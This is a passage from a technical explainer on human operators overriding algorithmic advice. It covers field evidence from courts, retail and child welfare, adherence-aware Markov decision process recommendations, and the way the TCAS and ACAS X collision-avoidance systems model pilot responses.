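1. For each judge, they set the algorithm's threshold so that it would release the same share of defendants as the judge does. A judge who is merely more lenient than the algorithm, but ranks defendants by risk in the same way, then has the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.
2. They estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below that threshold went free. The court assigns judges almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. A straight line through these invented figures reaches 18% at full release.
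3. They compare this estimate with the judge's actual rate. If the judge's rate is 20%, the overrides have added two percentage points.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

The extrapolation in the second step matters a great deal. An analysis that ignores the random assignment can show only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges do worse than the algorithm. The method also assumes that the judges' only goal is to prevent misconduct, as the law in that city requires. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other extrapolations and other definitions of misconduct.

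### What other field studies found

Sales forecasts largely avoid the selection problem, because the actual sales show how wrong both the original forecast and the adjusted one were. Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Perhaps planners need a definite reason to make a large adjustment, such as a planned promotion, but will make a small one on a hunch. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

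The car-parts retailer solved the problem by randomising. Its tool recommended which products to remove from which stores (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*). For each product, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and let the merchants decide for the rest. The 5.77% loss of profitability therefore comes from comparing similar stores, and the merchants' choice of which cases to override cannot explain it. The merchants' gains on growing products were smaller than their losses on mature and declining ones.

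*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, an undated summary of field data from a large retailer, reports a similar division. Managers' overrides could improve forecasts when there was little sales history or the environment was very uncertain, but could do harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy.

Evidence on hiring also favours the algorithm, though the comparison is weaker. Carrier Management (2015) describes research on more than 300,000 hires at 15 companies, where candidates took a job test and an algorithm rated them. Hiring managers chose worse candidates than the algorithm recommended, judged by how long people stayed in the job. Angelova and colleagues add that managers who overrode more often made worse hires overall. But a manager at an unpopular workplace might both override more and lose staff sooner,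 so this pattern alone would not prove that overriding caused the worse results.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study whether operators notice wrong advice. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, and if the predicted risk is above a threshold, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. After the tool launched, some of its inputs were wrongly recorded as zero, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

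Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The outcomes of the investigations supported this choice. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those marked by mistake. They were worse at spotting overestimates below the highest scores.

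This is good evidence that experienced operators can catch faulty advice, but catching a faulty input is easier than improving on a correct prediction. The workers could still open the county's records and see the family history the tool had misread. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. Staff who have only worked with the score might not do as well.

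Laboratory results are less encouraging. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses assessed intensive-care cases with and without AI predictions. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than with none, but 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones, even on cases that nurses handled easily without AI. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants adjusted recommendations less often when the errors were large than when they were small, and their adjustments reduced accuracy.

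*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed both when the human alone was more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Designers should therefore expect overrides to help mainly where operators are already better than the system, and should find out where that is instead of relying on an overall average.

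### Sorting overrides

To find out whether operators are right to deviate, the analyst can group contested cases by situation and direction of override, such as "new product, manager orders more than advised". For each group, the analyst estimates how much better or worse the override did than the advice would have done. The estimate has to come from a comparison that accounts for selection, such as one between randomly chosen stores or randomly assigned judges. Before looking at the results, the company should decide what difference is too small to matter.

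In this invented example, a retailer decides that anything under €5 per order is too small to matter. The ranges show the uncertainty of each estimate.

| Group of overrides | Gain from overriding, per order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| New product, manager orders more | €20 to €40 | Learn from |
| Mature product, manager orders less | −€16 to −€8 | Reduce |
| Manager moves delivery by a day | −€1 to €1 | Leave alone |
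| Manager reacts to a storm warning | −€400 to €1,400 | Not yet known |

The retailer should learn from a group's overrides if the group's whole range is above €5, reduce them if it is below −€5, and leave them alone if it is between −€5 and €5. Otherwise, the retailer needs more data. Each order in the storm group could matter a great deal, so the retailer should keep letting managers override there and record what happens, but not yet change the system based on their choices.

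The gain has to include everything the company cares about. If the retailer in the supermarket study had counted only the costs in its ordering system, the managers' decision to avoid busy days would have looked like a mistake. Operators should therefore say what they were trying to achieve before anyone calculates the gain. Some reasons for deviating are unacceptable whatever the gain. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a study of sentencing in which race helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

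Grouping decisions only by situation can also mix good and bad judgment. The best and worst judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Splitting the groups by operator would help, but the estimates for single judges were generally too imprecise to rate them reliably. A company with few decisions per operator will have the same problem, and may do better to split by the reason operators give.

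Some overrides can go into the "leave alone" group without a trial because the advised action is worth little more than the alternative. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri show that the total loss from non-compliance is the sum of the losses at each step. A refusal causes a large loss when the possible actions differ widely in value and the operator's own habits are poor.

In the example of the machine that wears out, the best policy earns about 8.64 a week. An operator who ignores advice to repair a worn machine earns 4 that week and faces the same choice the next week, so the refusal costs 8.64 − 4 = 4.64. With θ = 0.5, this happens once in twelve weeks, which lowers average earnings from 8.64 to 8.25 a week. An operator who repairs a working machine against the advice pays 5, earns nothing that week and still has a working machine, so the repair costs 8.64 + 5 = 13.64. If both kinds of override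 were equally common, the unnecessary repairs would deserve attention first.

For overrides in the "learn from" group, the designer still has to find out what the operators know. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops a way to use experts' agreement as training data when many of them make the same decision in the same kind of case. Experts can also agree because they share a bias, so it is safer to check the outcomes as well. Van Donselaar and colleagues built the supermarket managers' habits into a new method for adjusting the automatic orders. The method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock.

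## Computing advice for an operator who follows only part of it

Operators will still ignore some advice after a designer has fixed the faults that good overrides reveal. The designer can allow for this when computing what to recommend. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (*Management Science*, January 2026) model the process as a Markov decision process (MDP) and compute recommendations from that model, the operator's baseline policy and the adherence level θ.

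### Putting adherence into the calculation

Solving an ordinary MDP gives each state s a value v(s), the total reward that the best policy collects from there on. A discount factor λ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where r(s, a) is the expected reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. If the operator always obeys, v(s) is the largest Q(s, a). This condition is the Bellman equation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet change it to

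v(s) = θ × (largest Q(s, a)) + (1 − θ) × Q(s, baseline action)

If the operator's habits vary, the last term is an average over the actions they might take. The system controls only the first term, but refusals still affect the advice because v(s′) inside Q accounts for the operator's future refusals.

The same problem can be written as an ordinary MDP in which the "action" is the advice. Its rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages, with weight θ on the advised action and 1 − θ on the baseline. In the earlier example, repairing a worn machine costs 5 and waiting earns 4. For an operator whose baseline is to wait, with θ = 0.5, the advice "repair" has an average reward of 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 4 = −0.5, and the machine has an even chance of working the next week. Any standard MDP solver can take these averages as input.

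One such solver is value iteration. It starts with every value at zero, computes the right-hand side of the equation for every state, uses the results as the new values and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most λ.

### A five-state example

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use a five-state example to show the danger of ignoring adherence. The process starts in State 1, and each action determines the next state.

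| State | Reward per step | Possible next states | Baseline | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4 or 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 or 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

State 2 could stand for a new treatment that a doctor does not normally prescribe and would manage badly. With a discount factor of 0.5, the baseline reaches State 4 through State 3 and earns 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 0.50. An operator who always follows the advice also earns 0.1 in State 2, discounted to 0.05, for a total of 0.55.

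If θ = 0.5, four paths are equally likely:

- Following both pieces of advice leads through State 2 to State 4 and earns 0.55.
- Following the first and refusing the second leads through State 2 to State 5 and earns 0.05.
- Refusing both leads through State 3 to State 4 and earns 0.50.
- Refusing the first and following the second leads through State 3 to State 5 and earns nothing.

The average return is 0.275, just over half of what the operator earns without advice. If the operator follows the advice with probability θ, the average return is 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95), so the advice lowers the return unless the operator follows it more than 95% of the time.

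The operator's bad habit in State 2 causes about half of the damage, and the rest comes from the advice to go from State 3 to the worthless State 5. A designer who assumes full adherence could overlook this, because an operator who always follows the advice never visits State 3. Changing the advice there to "go to State 4" raises the return at θ = 0.5 from 0.275 to 0.40. The formula for the return becomes 0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9), which explains why Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give a threshold of 0.90. The best possible advice switches at that adherence level, whereas the original advice breaks even at 0.95.

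Below 0.90, the best the system can do is recommend the baseline route through State 3. Value iteration with θ = 0.5 finds this after a false start:

| Pass | Value of State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Best advice in State 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Either |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.5 | State 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 1.75 | State 3 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.538 | 0.875 | 1.875 | State 3 |
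| Limit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | State 3 |

State 2 looks better at first because of its small immediate reward. As the values in the table come to include later rewards, State 3 overtakes it. If the operator always obeyed, State 2 would be worth 1.1 and stay ahead.

A longer horizon raises the adherence level at which the best advice switches. With a discount factor of 0.99, that level is about 0.999. An operator who follows nine in ten pieces of advice, even the corrected version, then earns about 9% less than with no advice.

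Partial adherence can also help. If State 5 gives a reward of 2 per step instead of 0, the baseline and the original advice still yield 0.50 and 0.55, but an operator with θ = 0.5 gets 0.775. Each policy prescribes a good move in a state that it never reaches, and an operator who mixes the two policies sometimes reaches those states and makes those moves. Partial adherence can help in this way only if the advice is not optimal for the MDP. In the model, refusing optimal advice can therefore only reduce the reward, which is wrong when operators refuse because they know something that the MDP leaves out.

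### How the best advice changes with adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best advice changes in steps as θ falls, staying the same over a range of adherence levels before each switch. Another invented example shows why. A machine can be sound, worn or broken. It earns 10 a week when sound or worn and nothing when broken. Each week a sound machine has a 10% chance of becoming worn, and a worn one has a 10% chance of breaking. A repair costs 5, takes a week and makes the machine sound again. The operator never repairs anything without advice. The table gives average weekly earnings.

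| θ | System advises repair only when broken | System also advises repair when worn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.29 | 8.64 |
| 0.5 | 8.86 | 8.67 |
| 0.3 | 8.36 | 8.54 |
| 0.2 | 7.80 | 8.24 |

An operator who always follows the advice should run the machine until it breaks, since a worn machine earns as much as a sound one. But an operator with θ = 0.2 leaves a broken machine idle for four weeks on average before repairing it, so the system should advise repair before it breaks. This earlier advice becomes the better choice when θ falls below a threshold just under 0.39.

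Above some adherence level, the designer can ignore partial adherence and use the ordinary solution. In the five-state example with a discount factor of 0.99, that level is so close to 1 that the result is of little use. Adherence also does not change the best advice when the operator's actions do not affect which states come next, as when a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, though refusals still lower the return. Wherever the baseline policy already achieves the best possible value, the system can recommend what the operator would do anyway.

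If the system adjusts its advice correctly, the operator never does worse on average than without advice, because the system can always recommend the baseline, which the operator carries out whether or not they follow the advice. Greater adherence also never lowers the return from correctly adjusted advice, because the system could make an operator with θ = 0.8 behave like one with θ = 0.6 by giving the advice meant for θ = 0.6 three-quarters of the time and recommending the baseline otherwise. Both guarantees require the MDP, the baseline policy and θ to be correct.

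At very low adherence, the system should recommend whatever action would be best if the operator went straight back to their habits afterwards. That action can differ from the baseline, which contradicts Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's further claim that the baseline is the best advice whenever θ is close enough to zero. In the original two-state machine, an operator with θ = 0.1 earns 6.55 a week if the system advises repairing a worn machine, and 4 if it recommends the baseline of always waiting.

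### What ignoring adherence costs in simulations

In their preprint, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet test the method on a larger machine-replacement problem from earlier research. The machine has seven working conditions, a broken state, a normal repair state and a long repair state. The reward per step is 20 while the machine is working, 18 during a normal repair, 10 during a long repair and 0 when it is broken, with a discount factor of 0.99. For an operator who always follows the advice, the best policy is to wait in the first four conditions and repair in the last three or when the machine is broken.

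If the operator's habit is always to wait, this policy remains the best advice down to θ = 0.88. Below that, continuing to give it loses up to 13.34% of what the best adjusted advice would earn. The loss is largest when adherence is very low, and it changes sharply with small changes in θ between 0 and 0.20. If the operator repairs a broken machine unprompted, the loss is at most about 0.5% for θ above 0.35 and peaks at 4.01% below that.

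Their other simulation concerns drug doses. A patient moves between five levels of illness or dies, and higher doses burden the patient more. With full adherence, the best policy is a low dose in the two mildest states and a high dose in the other three.

| What happens without advice | Ordinary advice is still best for θ of at least | Largest loss from ignoring adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 0.82 | 6.52% |
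| Always a medium dose | 0.51 | 0.97% |
| Always a high dose | 0.20 | Close to 0% |

In these two problems, the baseline policy matters at least as much as θ. A designer with limited time should therefore find out what operators do in dangerous states before refining the estimate of θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend computing the return over a range of adherence levels before deployment. The percentages come from simulations in which operators behave exactly as the model assumes, so they do not measure how much a real plant or hospital would gain.

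### Operators who decide once

The formula fits an operator who decides independently at each step whether to follow the advice. The same adjusted advice is the best protection against an operator who refuses at the most damaging moments, as long as they give the advice a weight of at least θ at every step. But if the operator will accept changes to their habits in only a limited number of states, even estimating the worst case is computationally hard.

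The results are very different when operators decide once whether to follow the advice and stick to that decision. Suppose half the operators in the five-state example always follow the original advice and the other half never do. Their average return is (0.55 + 0.50)/2 = 0.525, compared with 0.275 if every operator decides afresh at each step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the ordinary solution is the best advice for such all-or-nothing operators, whatever the value of θ.

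An average adherence of 0.5 is not enough to choose the advice. Many participants in Schuler and Yang's drone experiment came closer to following all of the advice or none of it. Before adjusting the advice, the designer should check whether the same operators follow some of it and refuse the rest.

### When the adherence level is unknown

If the designer knows only a range for θ, the advice with the best worst case is the best advice for the bottom of the range, so the designer needs only a reliable lower limit. When θ is above that limit, other advice may earn more. If θ for the three-state machine could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, the system should advise early repair, which earns at least 8.24 a week. But if θ is really 0.9, early repair earns 8.65, while waiting for a breakdown would have earned 9.24.

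The alternative is to learn θ during operation. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, keep a running estimate, the number of times the operator has followed the advice divided by the number of observations. They combine it with Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action in each state from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. After each step, the system moves its stored value for the action part of the way towards a target:

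target = reward + λ × [θ × (best value in the next state) + (1 − θ) × (value of the baseline action there)]

Suppose the stored value is 50, the reward is 10 and λ is 0.9. In the next state, the best action is worth 60 and the baseline action 40. With θ = 0.5, these average to 50, so the target is 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55. Moving the stored value a tenth of the way to the target gives 50.5. Ordinary Q-learning calculates the target as if the operator will take the best action next, so the target would be 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64 and the new value 51.4.

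Faros and colleagues prove that the values converge to the correct ones if the moves shrink at a suitable rate. The proof requires every action to recur indefinitely in every state, including actions that a plant manager would not want to repeat. Their method also assumes that the baseline policy is known and that the operator's habits never vary. Otherwise, there would be no way to determine whether an operator who repaired the machine was following advice or would have repaired it anyway.

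Even then, only contested cases show whether the operator follows advice, and a system that updates θ only in those cases can get stuck on a wrong estimate. In the five-state example, a run of refusals could push the estimate below 0.90. The system would then recommend the baseline in State 1, so the operator would never reach State 2 and no more contested cases would arise to correct the estimate.

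A running average also responds slowly to change. If an operator follows 90 of the first 100 contested pieces of advice and then 6 of the next 20, the estimate is still 0.80. An average over only the last 20 would be 0.30, though it would be noisier. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest borrowing methods from research on changing environments, which assume that θ either drifts slowly or stays constant between sudden jumps.

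Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, avoid getting stuck by starting from an optimistic estimate. When the process and the baseline policy are known but θ is not, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Assume that the operator will follow every piece of advice.
2. Compute the best advice under that assumption and use it for one episode, meaning a run with a fixed number of steps.
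3. For each combination of state and advice, lower the estimate of θ to the highest level that still fits the observations.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new estimates.

The system keeps trying promising advice until the operator's refusals rule it out. This works because higher adherence can only raise the best achievable return, so overestimating the adherence level θ also overestimates that return. This reasoning holds if recommending an action never makes the operator less likely to take it. If the operator reliably did the opposite of what was advised, the system could do well by recommending the opposite of the best action.

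With high probability, the number of episodes in which the algorithm's advice falls more than ε short of the best return is at most on the order of H²S²A/ε², where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The corresponding bound for a general-purpose method is H times larger. With 20 steps, ten states, two actions and ε = 1, the algorithm's bound is 80,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms. Chen and colleagues report strong performance in their experiments, but a designer cannot rely on this worst-case bound to protect the first few hundred operators.

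### Adherence that depends on the advice, and the option of silence

Operators may be more willing to accept a small change than a large one, or less willing to follow advice about a critically ill patient. Both papers let θ vary with the state and the advised action. Suppose a large dose change would bring a gain of 10 but the doctor would accept it only 30% of the time, while a smaller change would bring a gain of 6 and be accepted 80% of the time. If refusing means keeping the old dose, the smaller change is the better advice, with an expected gain of 4.8 compared with 3. The blended MDP still works if it uses a separate θ for each combination of state and advised action.

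The two papers define θ differently, however. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, θ is the probability that the operator follows the advice, and an operator who doesn't follow it falls back on their habits, which may lead to the same action. In Chen and colleagues' model, θ is the total probability of the advised action, whatever the reason for it. The earlier operator did the advised thing in 80 of 100 decisions and would have done it unaided in 70, so θ is 1/3 in the first model and 0.8 in the second. Using 0.8 in the first model would greatly overstate how responsive the operator is to advice.

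Chen and colleagues also let the system give no advice, so that the operator acts as they usually would. To discourage needless advice, they subtract a fixed penalty β each time the system gives advice. They prove that whenever the system advises despite the penalty, following the best advice policy from then on is worth at least β more than giving no advice for the rest of the episode. Raising β gradually therefore shows which states need advice most.

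In the two-state machine with θ = 0.5, an average cycle lasts twelve weeks and earns 99. The machine is worn in two of those weeks, so advising only in worn weeks subtracts 2β per cycle. Without any advice, the operator would end up earning 4 a week, or 48 in twelve weeks. Advice is worthwhile if 99 − 2β exceeds 48, so β must be below 25.5. Advising "wait" in the other ten weeks would reduce the total further without changing anything the operator does. β has to be estimated from evidence on how operators respond to frequent messages.

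In *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri model compliance as a function separate from the process. When a new crew takes over, the designer need re-estimate only the compliance function, because the change of crew doesn't affect how quickly the machine wears out. In earlier work with Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, Sinchaisri computed "tips", small changes to people's current practice, assuming that people adopt small changes more readily. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet object that this and similar approaches still assume perfect adherence to the simpler advice.

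### When advice changes the operator

All these calculations assume that past advice does not affect how the operator responds to future advice. For the three-state machine at θ = 0.3, advising early repair earns 8.54 a week, compared with 8.36 for advising repair only after a breakdown. But operators may see no point in repairing a machine that still runs at full output. If the early advice annoys them enough to lower θ to 0.2, earnings fall to 8.24, and the adjusted advice does worse than the ordinary advice it replaced.

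There is field evidence that adherence depends on the content of the advice. In a study cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, Alibaba changed its box-size recommendations for orders where workers had more than a 50% chance of overruling them, and non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. A model with a separate θ for each action can describe workers who accept some boxes more readily than others, but not workers who trust the next recommendation more because the last one was sensible.

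A designer could add trust to the MDP's state, for instance by splitting "worn machine" into "worn machine, high trust" and "worn machine, low trust". The system cannot observe trust directly, so it would have to infer it from the operator's behaviour. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work that does this with partially observable MDPs, which track probabilities over hidden states and are much harder to solve than ordinary MDPs. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect that recomputing both advice and adherence at every step would be intractable for complex problems, and warn that any specific rule for how trust changes could be wrong.

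Advice may also change what operators want. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision maker who treats the recommendation as a reference point and dislikes losses relative to it. Such a person responds too strongly to advice, and withholding some recommendations can improve their decisions. Even when this operator rejects the advice, their choices no longer match the baseline policy, so both terms of the effective policy depend on the advice.

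Before relying on adjusted advice, the designer should try it with some operators and compare their later adherence with that of operators who received the ordinary advice. If the two groups differ in how often they follow the same kind of recommendation, a fixed adherence level θ is not good enough.

Even if θ varies with state and advice, the model allows only two outcomes at each step, the advised action or the operator's habitual one, so it cannot represent a driver who makes 80% of each advised change. Ma and colleagues' formulation can represent such partial responses, and so can the probabilistic pilot models that designers of aircraft collision warnings use.

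## Designing aircraft collision warnings for late, weak and opposite responses

Airliner collision warnings are the best-developed example of advice designed around an assumed human response. TCAS normally relies on the pilot to follow its resolution advisories (RAs), so its designers had to assume how a pilot would respond before they could decide when to warn and which way to send the aircraft.

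### How TCAS chooses an advisory

TCAS first extends both aircraft's paths at constant speed to see whether they will soon pass too close. If so, it chooses an RA in two steps, which Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe in simplified form:

1. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance when the aircraft are closest.
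2. It projects each possible RA in that direction and picks the weakest one that still gives the required distance.

Every projection uses the standard pilot model, which assumes a five-second delay and 0.25g acceleration. The target rate for a climb or descent is usually 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS also avoids sending an aircraft through the other's altitude if the opposite direction gives enough vertical distance, according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator. FAA slides from 2024 list the required distance as 300 to 700 feet.

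In this invented encounter, aircraft A is flying level, 100 feet above aircraft B, and they will meet in 25 seconds. TCAS tells A's pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. At 0.25g, about 8 feet per second squared, A takes 3.1 seconds to reach that speed. If the pilot waits d seconds before responding, the height gained in feet is

25 × (25 − d − 3.1/2)

This gives 461 feet for the assumed five-second delay and 336 feet for a ten-second delay. Each extra second of delay reduces the distance by 25 feet. The table shows the vertical distance between the aircraft when they meet, rounded to the nearest ten feet. In the last column, B also has TCAS, and its pilot descends exactly as advised.

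| What A's pilot does | B stays level | B descends as advised |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs after 5 seconds | 560 | 1,020 |
| Climbs after 10 seconds | 440 | 900 |
| Climbs after 5 seconds at half the advised rate | 340 | 800 |
| Does nothing | 100 | 560 |
| Descends after 5 seconds | 360 | 100 |

If the required distance is 400 feet and B stays level, the late response still achieves it, but the weak one does not. An opposite response does the most harm when the other pilot complies. If B stays level, A passes through B's altitude well before they meet and ends up 360 feet below. If B descends as advised, the two aircraft descend together and stay only 100 feet apart. Engineers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

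In earlier simulations that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS cut the estimated risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and by about 62 when both had it and both pilots responded.

### Strengthening and reversing an advisory

TCAS keeps recalculating the distance after it issues an RA. If the distance looks too small, TCAS can strengthen the RA, for example from a climb at 1,500 feet per minute to one at 2,500, or reverse it from a climb to a descent. For these later RAs, the designers assume a quicker and harder response, with a delay of 2.5 seconds and an acceleration of 0.35g.

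Suppose A's pilot has done nothing for ten seconds and TCAS then calls for a faster climb. If the pilot responds as the designers assume, A gains about 444 feet in the remaining 15 seconds, nearly as much as it would have under the original plan. But a pilot who missed the first RA may well be slow to follow the second. After another ten-second delay, A would gain only about 131 feet.

According to the FAA, pilots disregarded most initial RAs that told them to reverse their vertical direction, such as a climb RA during a descent. Version 7.0 therefore changed the first RA for two TCAS aircraft that are converging vertically but are still well apart. The first RA is now to limit vertical speed, since the pilots are probably about to level off anyway. TCAS strengthens the RA if it detects no response.

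Version 7.1 made some first RAs stronger. The old message "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" always called for a lower vertical speed, but some pilots increased theirs. The new message, "Level Off, Level Off", is harder to misread, but pilots receive it even when slowing to 1,000 feet per minute would be enough.

### When one pilot follows the advice and the other does not

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages every second so that one advises an upward manoeuvre and the other a downward one. The first unit to choose a direction restricts the other to the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at once, the unit with the higher transponder address changes its choice. This coordination doesn't ensure that either pilot follows the advice.

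On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS issued a climb advisory, but they followed the controller. The Boeing crew also descended, following their own TCAS advisory. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev crew received two conflicting instructions and followed the one from the controller, who was responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so they were not simply ignoring advice. TCAS does not take the controller's instructions into account. Pilots' procedures now give a resolution advisory (RA) priority over a controller's instruction, and controllers must stop giving instructions to keep aircraft apart once they know a pilot is responding to an RA.

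A pilot had also manoeuvred against an RA in a near collision over Japan in 2001. The two events led to changes in the rules for reversals. Version 7.0 could already reverse RAs between two TCAS aircraft, but it worked badly when both aircraft were climbing or descending close together because only one pilot was following the advice. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) describes a proposed change that would let TCAS consider a reversal earlier once it detected one aircraft moving against its RA. Version 7.1 added logic for these vertical chases.

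In the invented encounter, a reversal would tell A's pilot to descend and B's pilot to climb. A's pilot is already descending against the original RA, so only B's pilot, who complied, has to change direction. The reversal fails if A's pilot has just decided to obey the original RA. In an encounter between two TCAS aircraft, the system can make only one reversal in response to changed positions, so that reversal must be well timed.

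Designers can also plan for the worst thing the other pilot might do. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the two pilots as players in a game who decide independently. They prove that, from certain starting positions, one aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, whatever the other does. The proofs limit how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. They also assume that the pilot receiving the advice follows it, so they cover unexpected behaviour only by the other pilot.

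### ACAS X and its table of costs

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a newer family of systems, and one version, ACAS Xa, is meant to replace TCAS. ACAS X uses a large table in place of most of the hand-written rules. Designers compute the table before the system goes into an aircraft, modeling the encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP). For vertical advice, the state consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous RA and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.

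The calculation starts at the moment the aircraft meet, when each state either is or is not a near collision, and works backwards. A near collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA carries a small one. For each state one step earlier, the model gives the probability of every next state under each RA. Averaging the penalties of those next states, weighted by their probabilities, gives the expected total penalty for issuing that RA. The calculation then moves back another step.

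These costs determine how readily the system warns the pilot. In an early version of the method, a near collision costs 1 and a first RA costs 0.01. If later costs are ignored, a first RA is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

The ACAS X table, computed before the flight, accounts for uncertainty about what will happen next, including random accelerations by the other aircraft and a random delay before the pilot responds. During the flight, the system accounts for uncertainty about the current state by keeping a set of possible states with probabilities. It looks up the costs for each state and chooses the RA with the lowest average cost, weighted by those probabilities.

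A system designed for uncertainty may wait before issuing a resolution advisory (RA). When two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude and are still some distance apart, it may be best to give no RA until it is clearer which will be higher. TCAS projects only one future path for each aircraft, so it has no comparable way to calculate the value of waiting.

### Pilot response as a matter of chance

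*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) tested whether it matters if designers assume a fixed or a random pilot delay. In its random models, a pilot has a 1/6 chance each second of starting to follow a first resolution advisory. The average delay is still five seconds, but about half of pilots respond within three seconds, and 16% take ten seconds or more.

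When the RA changes, the pilot begins to follow the new one with probability 1/4 each second, which gives an average delay of three seconds. Two versions of the model differ in what the pilot does during this delay. In the simpler version, called linear, the pilot follows no advice. In the quadratic version, a pilot who was following the old RA keeps following it.

This assumption changes the advice. Suppose a pilot is following a descend RA and the aircraft needs to descend faster. Under the linear model, strengthening the RA might make the pilot stop descending, so the computed table keeps the original RA. Under the quadratic model, the pilot at least continues the descent, so strengthening is sometimes worthwhile. The quadratic model also leads to reversals in a wider range of situations, to allow for the time the pilot spends going the wrong way.

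In flight, the system cannot directly measure whether the pilot is responding, so it estimates the probability from the aircraft's vertical speed using Bayes' rule. Suppose the odds that the pilot is responding are 1 to 5, and the aircraft then begins a descent that is nine times as likely if the pilot is responding as if they are not. The odds become 9 to 5, a probability of 64%. The system uses this probability when it next looks up the penalties for keeping, strengthening or reversing the RA.

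Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer simulated half a million encounters based on US radar data. They compared TCAS with three tables, each computed for one type of pilot. The results below are the number of near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| Simulated pilots | Table for fixed delay | Table for linear model | Table for quadratic model | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
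| Linear model | 14.0 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 26.9 |
| Quadratic model | 9.3 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 20.6 |

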